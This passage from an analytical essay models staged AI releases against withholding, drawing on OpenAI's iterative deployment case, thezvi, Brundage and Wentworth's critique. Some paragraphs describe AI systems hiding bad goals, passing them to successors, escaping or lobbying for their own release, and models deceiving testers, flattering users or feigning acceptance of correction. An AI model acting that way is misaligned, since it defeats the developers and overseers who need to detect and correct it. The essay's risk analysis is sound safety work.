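In Gans's model, a staged rollout is never the best choice when adoption is reversible. Each extra user teaches as much as the last, so the best choice is always a full release or none. Guerreiro and colleagues assume instead that early users teach the most. In their model, the chance of learning about the hazard rises with the share of users in the test, raised to a power *α* below 1. Suppose a full release is certain to reveal the hazard. A test on 1 percent of users then finds it 10 percent of the time if *α* is 0.5, and 63 percent of the time if *α* is 0.1. To reach the 80 percent in the decision model, *α* would have to be about 0.05.

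The 80 percent figure is plausible for a fault that many users run into, but generous for a rare harm. If a harm strikes one user in 100 million, a release to 1 percent of a product's billion users has only about a 10 percent chance of including even one case. If the developer widened access whenever it saw nothing wrong, setting *d* to 0.1 would reduce the value of the safer stage in the table from +20 to about −46.

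### Small steps and a society that adapts

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment includes a benefit that the decision model leaves out. If AI improves gradually, hospitals, schools, software companies and governments can use each model to prepare for the next. Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". On this view, a developer that holds back several models and then releases a much stronger one makes everyone else adapt to one large change instead of several small ones.

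The benefit of learning from a release could be very large. Suppose this year's model prompts companies to repair their defences, so that next year's more dangerous model does 20 percent less damage. If next year's model has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 5,000, the repairs reduce the expected loss by 0.1 × 0.2 × 5,000, or 100. That equals the expected loss from releasing this year's model to everyone at once, so it would justify even the release stage that includes attackers. There is also evidence that companies learn from a model's use. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that its evaluations had missed, and the company found out only because its staff were using the model.

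The benefit depends on how good a guide this year's model is to next year's. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but expects sudden changes in which old safeguards stop working just as models' abilities become more dangerous. He also argues that anyone who waits for visible harm from a technology that improves exponentially will respond too late. If the possible damage doubles every four months and a government takes eight months to notice and react, its response will suit a danger a quarter of the current size.

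He thinks iterative deployment is useful only if developers use it "in part to figure out when to stop". He therefore defends OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, which Altman now calls a misplaced worry. Nobody knew beforehand what the full model would do, and OpenAI released it carefully to find out while it could still switch the model off. The test was not a mistake just because the model turned out to be harmless, and the same is true of a medical trial that finds no harm.

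Releases also affect other developers. thezvi calls ChatGPT a starting gun that brought money and attention into AI. If a release makes rivals hurry, society has less time to adapt to the next model, which somewhat weakens the rehearsal argument.

Another objection concerns the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, complained that the company's statement leans towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The decision model shows why that standard would be wrong. In the stage with attackers, release beats withholding only if the probability of a hazard is below about 7 percent. The standard would still lean towards release when a developer had good reason to think the probability was 20 percent but had nothing close to proof.

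OpenAI's statements allow for stopping. Altman expects periods when the company will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. OpenAI also accepted some delay when it paused part of its training in August 2026, although *Pacing our model development* states that the pause did not extend to all research or to customers' products. The pause shows that a company can slow down when it sees a reason to, but it is weaker evidence that the company would withhold a finished model that customers wanted.

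The argument that release helps people adapt is strongest when many people have to change their habits or repair their own systems, and when the near-term harms are small enough to recover from. It is a weaker reason to give everyone an ability that only a few thousand specialists can defend against, since a developer can show it to those specialists first.

### The gap between internal and public models

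A developer that delays a public release usually keeps using the model internally. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay published by AI Futures Notes in mid-2026, argues that such delays can make the world less safe. It focuses mainly on the risk of a takeover, in which an AI system with its own goals, or a small group that controls one, gains power over everyone else.

One argument against relying on checks before public release is that they come too late. A company uses a new model to do its AI research, and the model helps to build a stronger successor. If the first model has bad goals, it can pass them on. By the time the company is deciding whether to release a model strong enough to take over, that model may be able to hide its goals, win political support for its release, or escape. The time to intervene is earlier, when the company begins to rely on the first model for research.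 Meanwhile, if a check delays release, independent researchers can't study the newest model, the public doesn't see how fast AI is improving, and only a few people have access to the model's abilities.

Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally since 24 February 2026, and four months later the public still did not have it. The essay tentatively concludes that releasing the model soon after training would have been better. More generally, it advises against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use.

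This changes the last row of the decision model's table. Withholding scored zero on the assumption that a withheld model does no harm. If continued internal use had an expected loss of 25, withholding would score −25, and even the stage with attackers, at −19, would be better. The Hugging Face break-in in July is evidence that a withheld model can do harm, since the most active model in it was one that OpenAI never meant to release.

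The essay concedes that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the short run, and that the effect over one to five years is unclear. Public release also lets rivals use the model for their own research or train on its outputs, which speeds up the whole field. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback, though its guess is that the benefits are still larger. It adds that delaying public release might be a first step towards delaying internal use.

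The most natural reply is that if an internal model is dangerous, that is a reason to restrict its internal use rather than release it to everyone else. Isolation and monitoring might have protected Hugging Face, but public release would not have. OpenAI's August pause shows that a company can slow its training as well as its releases.

The other reply is that outsiders can learn about a model without a general release. The assessors who now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, can tell the public something about internal models. The essay guesses that limited access misses most of the benefit, because people don't take in what a model can do until they use it. This is probably true of the public and less true of officials and safety researchers, who could act on a report or on restricted access. So the argument for release works well against a delay that only keeps outsiders ignorant,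 but is much weaker if the developer also limits its own use of the model and reports what it finds.

### Problems that are hidden, sudden or final

Iterative deployment assumes that developers can see a problem, correct it and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth agrees that this works in most technical fields. He argues that if it also works for AI, people will probably fix the problems and survive. The cases in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly ones where iteration has failed, and he thinks safety research should concentrate on those.

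Some problems stay hidden because people reward hiding them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while the product gets worse. He thinks training a model on human ratings has the same effect, since it removes the faults that raters notice and leaves the ones they overlook. GPT-4o's flattery was a mild example. A more capable model might also deceive its testers deliberately.

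Other problems stay hidden because nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth describes a person who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, gets a design that works, and shares it online without thinking to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb. In a real case, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but the damage to people's health became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

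A problem may also arise suddenly if a model's abilities jump, and the first version with the new abilities would then have to be safe from the start. The first failure may also leave nobody able to correct it.

Each of these problems corresponds to a quantity in the decision model. If a problem is hidden, *d* is close to zero, and the expected loss is 100 however small the first stage is. If it is final, *s* is close to *L*, and the expected loss is again 100. If it is sudden, the developer may have measured *d* and *s* correctly for the last model but not know their values for this one.

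*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 reply, discusses whether developers could gradually make a hypothetical AI system accept correction reliably. The system is about as capable as a team of a thousand very clever people, and specialists watch its reasoning and internal workings. The essay gives a 25 percent chance that a jump in ability ruins the attempt, 50 percent for deception and 70 percent for confusion about what the developers want. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. Its author considers the project reckless but says nobody can know that it would fail.

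Much of the dispute is about what an AI's good behaviour proves. The reply compares training an AI with teaching algebra, where a student who passes one test may have cheated or memorised a trick, but one who passes many varied tests unaided very probably understands the subject. Wentworth answers that training rewards an AI for appearing to accept correction, which may be easier than actually accepting it. He adds that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are connected. In his view, other fields make progress when enough of their customers can recognise a bad product.

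Wentworth's answer seems right about the most capable models, which can tell when someone is testing them, but it is a less convincing argument against iteration in general. He opens by showing which failures would be worst but doesn't show how common they are, and most faults in current models are visible and recoverable. Developers can also iterate without releasing anything, by testing weaker models in isolation, and can learn a good deal before the first attempt that really matters. Even so, an 11 percent chance of success would be a poor reason to release a model. If the optimist in this debate is right, developers should practise on models whose failures they can survive.

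### When a stage is informative and safe enough

A stage is informative only if the hazard appears during it, someone notices the hazard, they notice it before the developer widens the release again, and the developer then stops. The probability *d* is the product of these four chances, each conditional on the ones before it. If each is 90 percent, *d* is about 66 percent, just above the 59 percent that the safer stage needed. If each is 80 percent, *d* is only 41 percent and the developer should withhold the model.

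The last of the four is the easiest to improve but also to neglect. If no result would change the plan, *d* is zero no matter how good the monitoring is. Before the stage begins, the developer should therefore name a finding that would stop the release, as in a medical trial, and estimate how likely the stage is to produce that finding if the hazard is real.

Whether a stage is safe enough depends on *s*, and the number of users is a poor measure of it. For an ordinary fault, *s* does shrink with the size of the group. For misuse, it depends on the most capable attacker who gets in. For an agent, it depends on which systems the model can reach, so one employee's session may put more people at risk than a million ordinary chats. The developer should estimate *s* as if the hazard were real and withdrawal came late. When *s* could include harm that society would not recover from, a fixed limit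 on *s* makes more sense than relying on a favourable average, because a 1 percent chance of such a loss is not equivalent to a small loss that is certain.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) make a similar distinction in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference. They prioritize a fast response for harms that are frequent and spread quickly. Where effects build up slowly, they recommend long-term monitoring and early adjustment. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they call for tests for dangerous abilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and a way to shut the model down.

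Testing before release is valuable partly because it can make a stage worth running that would otherwise be too dangerous. In the stage with attackers, *p* was 10 percent and the net value was −19. Suppose laboratory tests would catch half of all such hazards. If they find nothing, *p* falls to about 5.3 percent and the stage's net value rises to about +11. Even if the delay from testing reduces the net value by 5, testing first and running the stage only if no hazard is found is better than withholding the model.
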